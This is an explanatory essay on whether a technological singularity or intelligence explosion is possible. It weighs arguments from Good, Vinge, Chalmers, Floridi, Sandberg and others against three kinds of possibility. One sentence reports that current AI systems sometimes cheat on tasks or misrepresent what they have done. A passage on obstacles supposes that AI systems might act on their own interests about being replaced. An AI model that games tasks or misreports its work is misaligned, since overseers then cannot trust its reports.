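# Is a technological singularity logically, physically and practically possible?

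## What does it mean to say that a technological singularity is possible?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which humans can no longer predict or control machine-driven progress. In the most debated version, AI systems become good enough at AI research to design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn, and each round takes less time than the last. Writers call this runaway process an intelligence explosion and often call its result "the singularity". Answers to whether a singularity is possible range from "obviously" to "obviously not", partly because people mean different things by "possible" and "singularity".

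### Good and Vinge

The classic argument comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000, but nobody did. He guessed that it would run on "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess how its machine-designed successors would work. The idea predates Good's paper. A timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), includes a 1949 lecture in which John von Neumann argued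 that above some critical level of complexity, automata could build automata more complex than themselves, and that the process could become explosive.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that can design a better one might improve on itself only slightly, or take a long time to do it. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, machines could keep getting better forever, but more and more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection against Good by name, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find, or if the self-improvement loop runs into a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process however abundant the others become.

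Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He called the event a singularity because existing models of the future stop working at that point. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and even very powerful machines would never "wake up". He did not expect this. "If the technological Singularity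 can happen, it will," he wrote, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country that bans it just lets someone else get there first.

### What AI research is, and how AI could do it

A modern AI system is mostly a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Developers can improve such systems with more and better chips, or with better software, which includes the training data, the algorithms and the code. To improve the software, a researcher typically starts with an idea for a change, such as a new kind of training data or a different way of adjusting the numbers. She writes the code, runs a small experiment, and judges from the results whether the change will still help at a larger scale. Developers include the promising changes in a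 full training run, then refine and test the resulting system.

Nearly all of this happens on computers, so AI systems could plausibly do it. They can propose the change, write the code, run the experiment and interpret the output, and many of these steps have a clear measure of success. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The best systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 they managed tasks that take experts a few seconds. In one early demonstration, an automated pipeline proposed research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But these systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and people still have to step in. GPT-6 fails some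 of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced humans can solve in hours or days.

The feedback loop works only if AI systems that are better and faster at research amount to a larger research workforce, and that workforce produces still better AI systems. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. The loop could run quickly if the gains came from software, because a company can put an improved system to work on the next round almost at once, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first.

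Feedback of this general kind has long existed in chip design, where better chips run better design software, and it has not caused an explosion. It would be new for the human share of the work to shrink towards zero, so that each advance sped up almost the whole process instead of one part of it.

### Three kinds of possibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) begins with examples of things that cannot happen, for different reasons. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what the words mean. Nothing can travel faster than light, because that would violate the laws of nature. And no one can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast.

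Each of these has a counterpart in the debate about the singularity:

- **Logical possibility.** The description of the event contains no contradiction, and no theorem rules it out. (Some philosophers divide this further. Salmón, for one, treats mathematical possibility as a separate category, broader than natural possibility.)
- **Physical possibility.** The laws of nature permit the event, whether or not anyone could ever build the thing.
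- **Practical possibility.** People could bring the event about with the resources, knowledge, time and institutions that they have or will have.

Anything practically possible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible, but the reverse is not true in either case. A spaceship that travels faster than light involves no contradiction, but physics forbids it. Crossing the Atlantic in an hour, at an average of about 5,600 kilometres per hour, is physically possible, but no airline offers it.

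A proof that runaway self-improvement is contradictory would therefore show that a singularity is physically and practically impossible too. An electricity shortage in 2030, by contrast, would not show that it is physically impossible. Practical possibility would imply physical and logical possibility, but showing only that the idea is consistent would establish the least demanding of the three claims and leave nearly all of the work to do. Practical possibility also changes over time, because knowledge and resources do. Critics of the singularity often argue that nobody can bring one about now and wrongly conclude that nobody ever will be able to.

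Another everyday sense of "possible" causes confusion here because it describes what somebody knows. "Fred cannot be the killer" means that the evidence rules Fred out, and "a singularity is possible" often means only that no evidence has ruled it out yet. Something can be possible in this sense even if it could never have happened. The Encyclopedia's example is gold with atomic number 78. Nobody could exclude it before doing the chemistry, although on the usual philosophical view a substance with a different atomic number would not be gold.

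Likelihood is separate from these kinds of possibility. A fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, but the chance is about one in a million. A likelihood is also somebody's estimate, and for the singularity it usually combines doubt about whether people could bring one about with doubt about whether they would if they could. Suppose two forecasters both put the likelihood at 10%. Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that a singularity is practically possible, and a 50% chance that it happens if so. Bob is certain that people could bring one about but thinks there is only a 10% chance that they will. A breakthrough in automated research should change Ann's estimate a lot and Bob's hardly at all.

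Vinge claims that if a singularity can happen, it will. This assumes a 100% chance that people will go through with it. That assumption is about politics and competition, and nothing about how self-improvement works supports it. Philosophers, especially David Chalmers, have since argued more carefully from "possible" to "likely".

### The answer depends on the definition

In September 2026, two groups of researchers used "intelligence explosion" to mean different events. One would very probably violate the laws of physics, and policymakers might have to plan for the other.

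| The event | Whose definition | Where the main doubt lies |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Cunningham and colleagues, for "intelligence explosion" | Physical |
| AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs | Cunningham and colleagues, for "self-sustaining acceleration" | Practical: is the feedback strong enough? |
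| Advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less | Chan and colleagues, for "intelligence explosion" | Practical: how large is the speed-up, and how long does it last? |

Self-sustaining acceleration and very rapid progress can each occur without the other. If AI progress ran at 10% a year, then 11%, then 12%, with no extra people or chips, the acceleration would be self-sustaining, but nobody outside the field would notice for a long time. If automation instead made research ten times faster for one year, after which the easy discoveries ran out and progress dropped back, a decade of advances would arrive in twelve months. That is close to what Chan and colleagues have in mind, though the acceleration would not have sustained itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that acceleration that meets their definition may not last, because the feedback can weaken over time.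 They add that even a temporary period of it would be notable.

They call AI research "automatable" once AI can make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Research could be automatable without being automated, since companies might still employ human researchers because of regulation or slowness to change. They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might improve rapidly at finding better algorithms while improving far less at everything else that the economy values. An acceleration confined to finding algorithms would count as self-sustaining, but it's not clear that it would produce a technological singularity in any sense Vinge would have recognised.

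Vinge's definition is harder to test than any in the table, because whether technology is "beyond human prediction" depends on who is predicting and how far ahead. A person could reasonably say that technology passed that point long ago.

### Doublings that halve

A standard illustration shows what happens to "possible" when the definition shifts. Imagine AI systems that do all AI research and whose speed doubles in 12 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 6 months, the one after that 3 months, then six weeks, and so on. The total time for all the doublings, infinitely many of them, is

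12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − ½) = 24 months.

The arithmetic is sound because an endless series of shrinking numbers can have a finite sum. After *n* doublings, 24 ÷ 2ⁿ months remain before month 24.

| Doubling | How long it takes | Speed by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 2 times |
| 2nd | 6 months | 4 times |
| 3rd | 3 months | 8 times |
| 4th | 1.5 months | 16 times |
| 10th | about 17 hours | about 1,000 times |
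| 20th | about 1 minute | about 1 million times |
| 50th | about 56 billionths of a second | about 1 quadrillion times |

Infinite speed in finite time is therefore logically possible, at least on this evidence, but it is not physically possible. By the fiftieth doubling, having an idea, testing it and building the successor would all have to happen in the time light takes to travel about 17 metres, which is less than the length of a large data centre. The doublings stop well before that, and the practical question is how many occur first.

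Training time is one thing that could stop the acceleration. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can now take three months or more. If every doubling needed a new three-month run that couldn't be shortened, speed would follow the schedule for three doublings, reaching 8 times the original after 21 months, and then double every three months.

This is plainly not a singularity under the infinity definition, because the acceleration would sustain itself for only 21 months before giving way to a constant rate of growth. But the system would then make as much progress every twelve months as it originally made in four years, which is at least a modest case of years compressed into months. If the shortest possible cycle were one day instead of three months, the schedule would hold for nine doublings, a 512-fold increase.

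The example also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thinking. If each one needed twice as much thinking as the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed and every doubling would take 12 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each needed three times as much, the doublings would take 12, 18 and then 27 months, and growth would keep slowing. How much harder the discoveries get is an empirical question that a separate literature studies.

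Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, had used a version of the example. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he called it an illustration of positive feedback and said that it "does not describe a plausible situation", since nothing justified continuing the assumed doubling time indefinitely. He still considered the projection pessimistic, because it included increases in speed but not in intelligence.

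### Floridi: not impossible, only implausible

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, then at the University of Oxford, used the distinction between possibility and likelihood to argue against the singularity. In spring 2015, he concluded in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible". By "true AI" he meant the kind in films, a machine with a mind like HAL 9000. He mocked believers as a church of "Singularitarians" and was almost as critical of the "AItheists", who claim to have proved that machines can never think.

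He gave several reasons. The mere logical possibility of something gives you little reason to expect it. There is no contradiction in supposing that an unknown relative has just died and left you $10 million, but you should not spend the money. Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the steep early part of an S-shaped curve, which later flattens. He cited a joke in *The Economist* that extrapolated the growth in the weight of farmed turkeys until, within 6,000 years, they dwarfed the planet. Nobody had any idea how to begin engineering true AI, not least because people understand so little about the brain. The successes of existing machines had not brought it any closer. A phone that beats a chess master is "no cleverer than a toaster" because it does the task without any understanding, as a dishwasher does when it washes dishes.

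A year later, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi disputed Good's argument directly and used Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of the state of the art. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and removed it 16 hours later, after users had taught it to praise Hitler. Floridi wrote that Tay worked "no better than kitchen paper", because it absorbed whatever people told it.

He also offered to bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize before 16 July 2018, and said he would eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if one did. The prize was a contest based on Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. No program won the gold medal by that date, but the bet covered only about three years, and his judgment of "utterly implausible" had no time limit.

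His point about logical possibility stands, and no AI system could ever refute it. The S-curve argument is also partly right. Rapid progress since 2015 does not show that progress will continue, and anyone who extends a trend indefinitely is wrongly assuming that the future must resemble the past. But knowing that progress follows an S-curve is not enough to predict when it will level off. An S-curve can level off after three doublings or after thirty, and thirty would make the world unrecognisable.

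The claims about engineering have held up poorly. Tay is no guide to systems that carry out days of research work. More importantly, developers built those systems without first working out how the brain produces intelligence, so ignorance about the brain was a much weaker obstacle than Floridi supposed. (Good also thought that designing the machine would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, though his bet on artificial neural circuitry looks rather sound.) A defender of Floridi can reply that none of this is *true* AI. That may be right, since current systems' performance on research tasks does not prove that they understand anything.

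This reply no longer supports Floridi's conclusion. He moved from "we have no idea how to build true AI" to "any concern about the appearance of some superintelligence is laughable". But the feedback loop requires only that machines do the work of AI research, which includes running experiments, writing code and judging what to try next. If a machine can do this work the way a dishwasher cleans dishes, it can build a better machine, and whether it understands what it is doing makes no difference to the speed. Floridi's distinction between performing a task and understanding it still holds, but it is no longer an argument against an intelligence explosion.

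Evidence that some part of research can't be done without understanding would still support Floridi's view. The debugging problems that GPT-6 fails are a small sign of that, or perhaps only of the limits of systems in 2026. Floridi also warned that the last people you should ask whether something is possible are those with "abundant financial reasons to reassure you that it is". That warning still applies, because several of Chan's co-authors work for AI companies and much of the evidence about automated research comes from the companies' own reports.

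## How do philosophers argue from possible to likely, and what could defeat the argument?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's reasoning in *The Singularity* as an argument with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, which does not require speed or intelligence to become infinite.

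### The argument in three steps

Chalmers's argument uses three levels of intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued that:

1. People will build AI within centuries (the equivalence premise).
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades (the extension premise).
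3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades (the amplification premise).

Chalmers concludes that AI++ will exist within centuries, give or take a century, but he qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on the research could be one.

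These time scales are deliberately cautious. Chalmers thought "within years" was a reasonable guess for the later steps, but he wanted premises that sceptics would find hard to reject. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but its arrival before 2040 would surprise him. He distrusted forecasts based on faster chips because he thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms.

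The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since human intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers (2012) pointed out that three centuries at this rate would add 90 points. That might reach AI+, but it is far less than the gap between a human and a mouse.

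### Why expect human-level AI at all?

Chalmers relied mainly on what he called the emulation argument, which starts from the fact that brains already have this level of intelligence. The brain is a machine in the sense that its parts obey laws. People will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. A simulation that behaves like an intelligent person is an AI, so absent defeaters there will be AI.

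Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, denies that any ordinary computer could do this, because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replied that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle holds that even a perfect simulation might understand nothing. Chalmers measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so this objection, like Floridi's, does not affect his argument. Another possible objection is that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence for a version strong enough to block the argument.

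The claim about timing is much less secure than the claim that brains are machines. When the literary scholar Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate, Chalmers replied with what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates". He allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual cells and their connections, another century for whatever remained inside the neurons, and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

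Chalmers also argued from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution may have produced it only through extraordinary luck. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about the question would live on one of those planets, so our own existence is poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this problem in their commentary, and Chalmers responded by giving the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He thought intelligence in octopuses, which evolved separately from ours, was better evidence because this selection effect does not undermine it.

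Neither argument describes how AI has developed. Today's systems came from machine learning, which Chalmers had listed as one possible route without committing to it. The emulation argument is now mostly a fallback, because even if machine learning stalled, brains would still show that ordinary matter can be as intelligent as a person.

### From human level to far above it

Chalmers's extension premise depends on AI coming from an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Machine learning looks extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

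Brain emulation is the method that best supports the equivalence premise, but it gives little direct support to the extension premise. A more accurate emulation is a more faithful copy of the same mind, and no cleverer than the original. Chalmers recognised this and suggested that emulated researchers, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would help find a method that can be extended to greater intelligence. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption.

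The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can design one 10% more intelligent than the best that people can design. Its successor is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as intelligent as people, the next is 1.33 times as intelligent, and so on. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough to reach it.

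The thesis could fail in different ways, and small changes to the pattern of gains have huge effects:

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Generations needed to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times | 117 times | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | about 60 billion billion |
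| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … (half as much each time) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | never |

In the middle row there is no ceiling on intelligence, and every machine really does design a better one. There is still no singularity.

The thesis also leaves out how long a generation takes. At ten years each, 49 generations would take 490 years, which is not "within decades". Chalmers filled this gap by assuming that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

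To support the thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design abilities is small on any scale that includes mice, yet Turing helped to design the computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. The comparison gives the thesis some support, but Turing also had training and colleagues that the average person lacks. More importantly, the thesis is about designing intelligence, and Turing's computer was not more intelligent than he was.

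In 2012, Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it. Thorstad (2022) later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the hypothesis needs scientifically implausible growth and that Chalmers's defence of it fails.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a good test of the reasoning. If we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher, that superteacher could train even better ones, because teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and the result would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he expected the limits of the brain to make the gains shrink. AI design may avoid those limits, because a designer can give a machine more memory or processors, whereas a teacher has to work with the pupil's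 existing brain. But an AI that is 10% better at design won't necessarily produce a successor that is 10% better at design.

### Where the argument moves from "can" to "will"

The argument is strongest on physical possibility. Human brains exist, so the laws of nature permit human-level intelligence. Chalmers added that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to the highest level physics allows. This makes AI++ physically plausible but does not prove that it is possible.

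The claims about emulating brains within centuries, extending the method and designing ever better successors concern practical possibility. They are predictions that people, and then machines, will be able to do these things.

Chalmers relied on his definition of a defeater to get from having a capacity to using it. He assumed that anyone who can do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances. He counted missing motives and bad circumstances as defeaters, so the condition "absent defeaters" guarantees that the capacity is used. The argument does not give the probability that defeaters will be absent.

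Suppose Carol gives each of the three premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, and thinks there is a 50% chance that no defeater intervenes. Her probability that AI++ arrives this way should be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 26%. Chalmers's arguments bear on the three 80% figures but not on the 50%, which has to come from elsewhere, such as a view about politics or nuclear war.

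### Three classes of obstacle

Chalmers summarised his account as self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation. Each of these can fail, which gives three classes of obstacle.

Structural obstacles are those that would prevent the self-amplification. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or they might be unable to design anything more intelligent than themselves, even if it could exist. Returns might also diminish, as in the lower rows of the table above. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious of these obstacles. He was less worried that designers would get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, because intelligent designers can also spot a promising design that is quite different and switch to it directly.

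A correlation obstacle arises when the ability that grows explosively doesn't bring with it the abilities people care about. Machines might become extremely good at programming without getting better at solving scientific or social problems. Chalmers thought a link to scientific ability was more plausible than a link to happiness. However, he noted that a system needn't be good at something if it can design another system that is.

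A manifestation obstacle prevents an existing capacity from being used. It may be situational, such as a war or an energy shortage, or motivational. For motivational reasons, people might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ systems might conclude that creating their own replacements is not in their interests. Chalmers considered manifestation obstacles the most serious class and thought motivational defeaters were the most likely of all.

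Chalmers was not confident that such restraint would hold. When he discussed a possible government ban with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not impose one, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. This is Vinge's argument about competition, though one group at a military academy is a small sample. Chalmers also considered whether a single AI+ with a strong desire to create better successors would be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance. It might be if it came first, but if other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to stop it.

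His ranking depends on accepting the proportionality thesis. Someone who expects each gain to be half the previous one should rank structural obstacles first, because growth would level off even without a ban.

### Sandberg's limiting factors

Chalmers dealt with obstacles in general terms. On 19 January 2011, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked more concretely on the Extropy mailing list what most limits how fast intelligence can amplify itself. He suggested seven candidates: economic growth, available investment, gathering information through experiments, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth (how much data can move between parts of a system), and delays due to the speed of light.

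The AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) answered him point by point in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They began with a machine that understands its own design and can do AI research as well as the best humans, and asked whether it could go on to make discoveries at 100 or 1,000 times the human rate. They would have counted even a century-long rise to that rate as "an explosion of sorts".

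On growth and investment, they argued that no government or large company would ignore a working machine of this kind, and that even in a weak economy, countries would compete to fund the work as they did in the space race.

Experiments are harder to speed up because some depend on processes that cannot be hurried, such as pregnancy or the growth of a silicon crystal. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that people who run laboratories today complain about the cost and scarcity of good scientists, not about slow experiments. They thought it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limit set by the speed of experiments at the same time as the limit set by the supply of scientists. They also expected researchers to invent quicker experiments.

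This shows that nature's speed is not the main limit *now*, but it doesn't show how far away that limit is, and abundant thinking would bring us up against it. If a project needs nine months of thinking and three months of experiments, making the thinking 1,000 times faster still leaves just over three months of work, an overall speed-up of about four. For the whole project to go nearly 1,000 times faster, the experiments would also have to become about 1,000 times faster.

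If the software proved too complex to improve, Loosemore and Goertzel thought the machine could leave it alone and move to faster hardware. But a writer on the forum LessWrong objected that they had said too little about complexity, since designing hardware may also require very difficult computation. Developing a new chip takes physical experiments too, so avoiding one item on Sandberg's list means facing another.

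Hardware might slow the explosion at first. If the first such machine needed a top supercomputer, people could build perhaps hundreds of copies within a couple of years, but not a million. Loosemore and Goertzel expected this to delay the explosion, not prevent it, because hardware gets cheaper and the machines would help to improve it. Copying matters a great deal to their case because a human expert takes decades to train, while a trained machine could be copied to create a whole community of experts.

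They did not expect bandwidth between machines to matter much, because researchers can divide most problems into parts, but bandwidth inside a machine could matter more. If every item in working memory needs a connection to every other item, 100 items need 4,950 connections and 1,000 items need 499,500. That could limit how deeply a machine thinks, though at first it would not limit how fast. They considered the speed of light a remote worry, since neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond and electronics could plausibly do so 1,000 times faster.

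Most of these replies are individually reasonable. But Sandberg had asked what limits the *speed* of the process, and Loosemore and Goertzel treated his list as a case against its happening at all. Showing that no factor stops the explosion does not answer his question. They also admitted an "irreducible uncertainty", since some tiny, unanticipated factor could determine the speed. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the explosion should not be a matter of serious doubt.

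### Is the argument too vague to be wrong?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk at the City University of New York, harshly criticized it. He complained that Chalmers had not defined the levels of AI or offered positive reasons for the premises. He also thought the qualifier "absent defeaters" reduced the whole argument to a claim that is true unless something makes it false.

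The published paper answers part of this by defining the levels, at least relative to some measure of intelligence, and arguing for each premise. Chalmers also specified that not everything that would prevent a singularity counts as a defeater, because otherwise the conclusion would be nearly trivial. Diminishing returns, for instance, would make the amplification premise false, but they are not a defeater.

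Chalmers would turn out to be wrong if civilisation prospered for another 500 years, with plenty of money and keen researchers, and nobody managed to build AI+. Shortages are harder to classify. If the machines stall for lack of energy, a defeater may have intervened, or they may never have had the capacity. Chalmers admitted that the line is blurry and said that little in his argument depended on it. But it matters to whether a singularity is practically possible, because a permanent shortage would mean that it isn't.

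In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, one of the 26 commentaries, the philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that Chalmers's reasoning proves "both too much and too little". If it were right, Prinz argued, a singularity would probably have happened already. He drew on Bostrom's simulation argument, in which superintelligent beings would run so many simulated worlds that most creatures like us would live in one. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them. Prinz added that we might also destroy ourselves through weapons or environmental damage.

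Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably leave millions of simulations running unwatched and collect the statistics at the end, so they would have little to fear from any of them. On weapons and environmental damage, he was content with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters. This is a fair defence of the argument, but it concedes a lot, because that conclusion could be true even if Prinz were right that we are doomed and a singularity never happened.

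Pigliucci's other complaint, that nobody knows how to define or measure intelligence, is substantive and harder to answer. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that on the linear scale the futurist Ray Kurzweil uses, a system that beats people at one task still ranks below them because it can do so few others.

Chalmers also gave a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". It starts with an ability, G, such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. Programming ability might qualify. A second ability, H, is something people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, that rises when G rises enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, both G and H will explode unless something defeats the process. Pigliucci had heard something like this in Chalmers's talk and dismissed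 "G" as unspecified. But the idea is much clearer when G is a specific ability such as programming, and people can test whether better programs write better programs.

The measurement problem remains. Suppose successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a programming test, so each is 100% better than the last. The same machines could instead be scored by the number of doublings from a score of 1, which gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. The gains are now 100%, 50% and 33%, and the proportionality thesis fails, although the machines haven't changed. Chalmers knew this and required a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence. But intuition is little help in choosing between these scales for machines that nobody has encountered. A measure with practical meaning, such as how much research a system completes in a month, would be better.

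The AI researcher Drew McDermott made a related objection, that ever smaller improvements approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each generation as better by at least a fixed amount, so the gains cannot shrink to nothing. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether such machines will exist. Chalmers then argued that speed and numbers might be enough without much greater intelligence, and imagined a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so doing even one genius's work in a second would take a 158-million-fold speed-up. Loosemore and Goertzel considered a thousand-fold speed-up enough.

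### What each obstacle threatens

The table below sorts the obstacles by what each would show if it were real. "Likelihood" means that people could still bring about a singularity but might not.

| Obstacle | What it threatens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence has an upper limit near the human level | Physical possibility | The laws of nature would leave nowhere higher to go |
| Humans cannot design anything more intelligent than themselves | Practical possibility | AI+ could exist, but nobody could make it |
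| Returns diminish | Practical possibility | Better machines keep coming, but too slowly or with gains too small to matter |
| The exploding ability does not bring others with it | Practical possibility, for the missing abilities | Programming might explode while science does not |
| Too little growth or investment | Practical possibility if the money cannot be found; otherwise likelihood | Being unable to pay is different from choosing not to |
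| Slow experiments | Practical possibility | Faster thinking does not shorten every wait |
| Software complexity | Practical possibility | Improving the design may be too hard even for the machine |
| Scarce hardware or energy | Practical possibility if permanent; otherwise timing | A temporary shortage only delays the process |
| Bandwidth and the speed of light | Physical possibility for unlimited growth; practical possibility for smaller explosions | Physics sets a ceiling, but it may be far above the human level |
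| War or another disaster | Likelihood; practical possibility if the damage is permanent | The capacity existed until events destroyed it |
| People or machines decide not to continue | Likelihood | They could do it but do not |

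## Does logic or mathematics rule it out?

Most of the obstacles that Chalmers and Sandberg listed depend on facts about the world, such as how long experiments take. Some critics make the stronger claim that logic or mathematics rules out machines as intelligent as people, or machines that keep improving themselves. If they are right, more money and better hardware will not make such machines possible.

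### Gödel's theorem

One of the oldest of these arguments starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem covers any system F of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and that never contradicts itself. Gödel showed how to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

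The philosopher John Lucas applied this to minds in 1961, and Penrose did so later. A computer that produces mathematical proofs is equivalent to some system F. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, although F cannot prove it. Lucas and Penrose concluded that no computer can do everything a human mathematician can.

The weak step is "see that G is true". Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that much too. The mathematician outdoes F only if she also knows that F is consistent. She may know this about a simple system, but a system that could do everything human mathematicians can would probably be far too complicated for her to check. She can't take the consistency of her own reasoning for granted either. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell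 showed him that they led to a contradiction.

People also have blind spots of this kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that does not make them more intelligent than him.

Chalmers also thinks that Gödelian arguments fail. Even if one succeeded, it would have little to do with AI research, because a machine can write better training code without recognising that its own Gödel sentence is true.

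### Can a computer create something more powerful than a computer?

Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI and reasoning laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, called the singularity "a mathematical impossibility" in the Mind Matters podcast interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve* (2022). He had argued for this view in his commentary on Chalmers's paper.

Bringsjord's argument relies on the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, which follows rules step by step and never runs out of memory. A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, but Turing proved that there are some problems it can't solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Bringsjord put Turing machines in a class called M2. His higher class, M3, contains hypothetical machines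 that could solve problems Turing machines can't.

An M2 machine cannot write a program that belongs in M3, because an ordinary computer can run any program that an ordinary computer can write. Bringsjord concluded that a series of AI systems starting in M2 would never reach AI++. He also argued that humans are in M3, in which case AI systems limited to M2 could never even match us.

Chalmers's best reply is that we can infer very little about a system's intelligence from its class. If humans are in M2, then mice, apes and Einstein are all in M2, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think Einstein is near the top. The history of AI supports Chalmers. A chess program from the 1950s and GPT-6 both run on ordinary computers, so all the progress between them happened inside M2.

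Chalmers also pointed out that the theorem covers only a computer working with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can imitate, an M2 machine with robot arms might assemble a device that uses them, and that device would be in M3. If our brains are in M3, engineers could use whatever natural process puts them there, which is the same answer he gave to Penrose.

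*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises a related argument by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann. Wiedermann placed human-level intelligence at a particular level in an infinite hierarchy of problems and argued that machines could not in practice go beyond that level. But he accepted that future machines would solve the same problems as humans, much faster and more reliably. Designing AI systems is one of those problems, so he conceded most of what an intelligence explosion would require.

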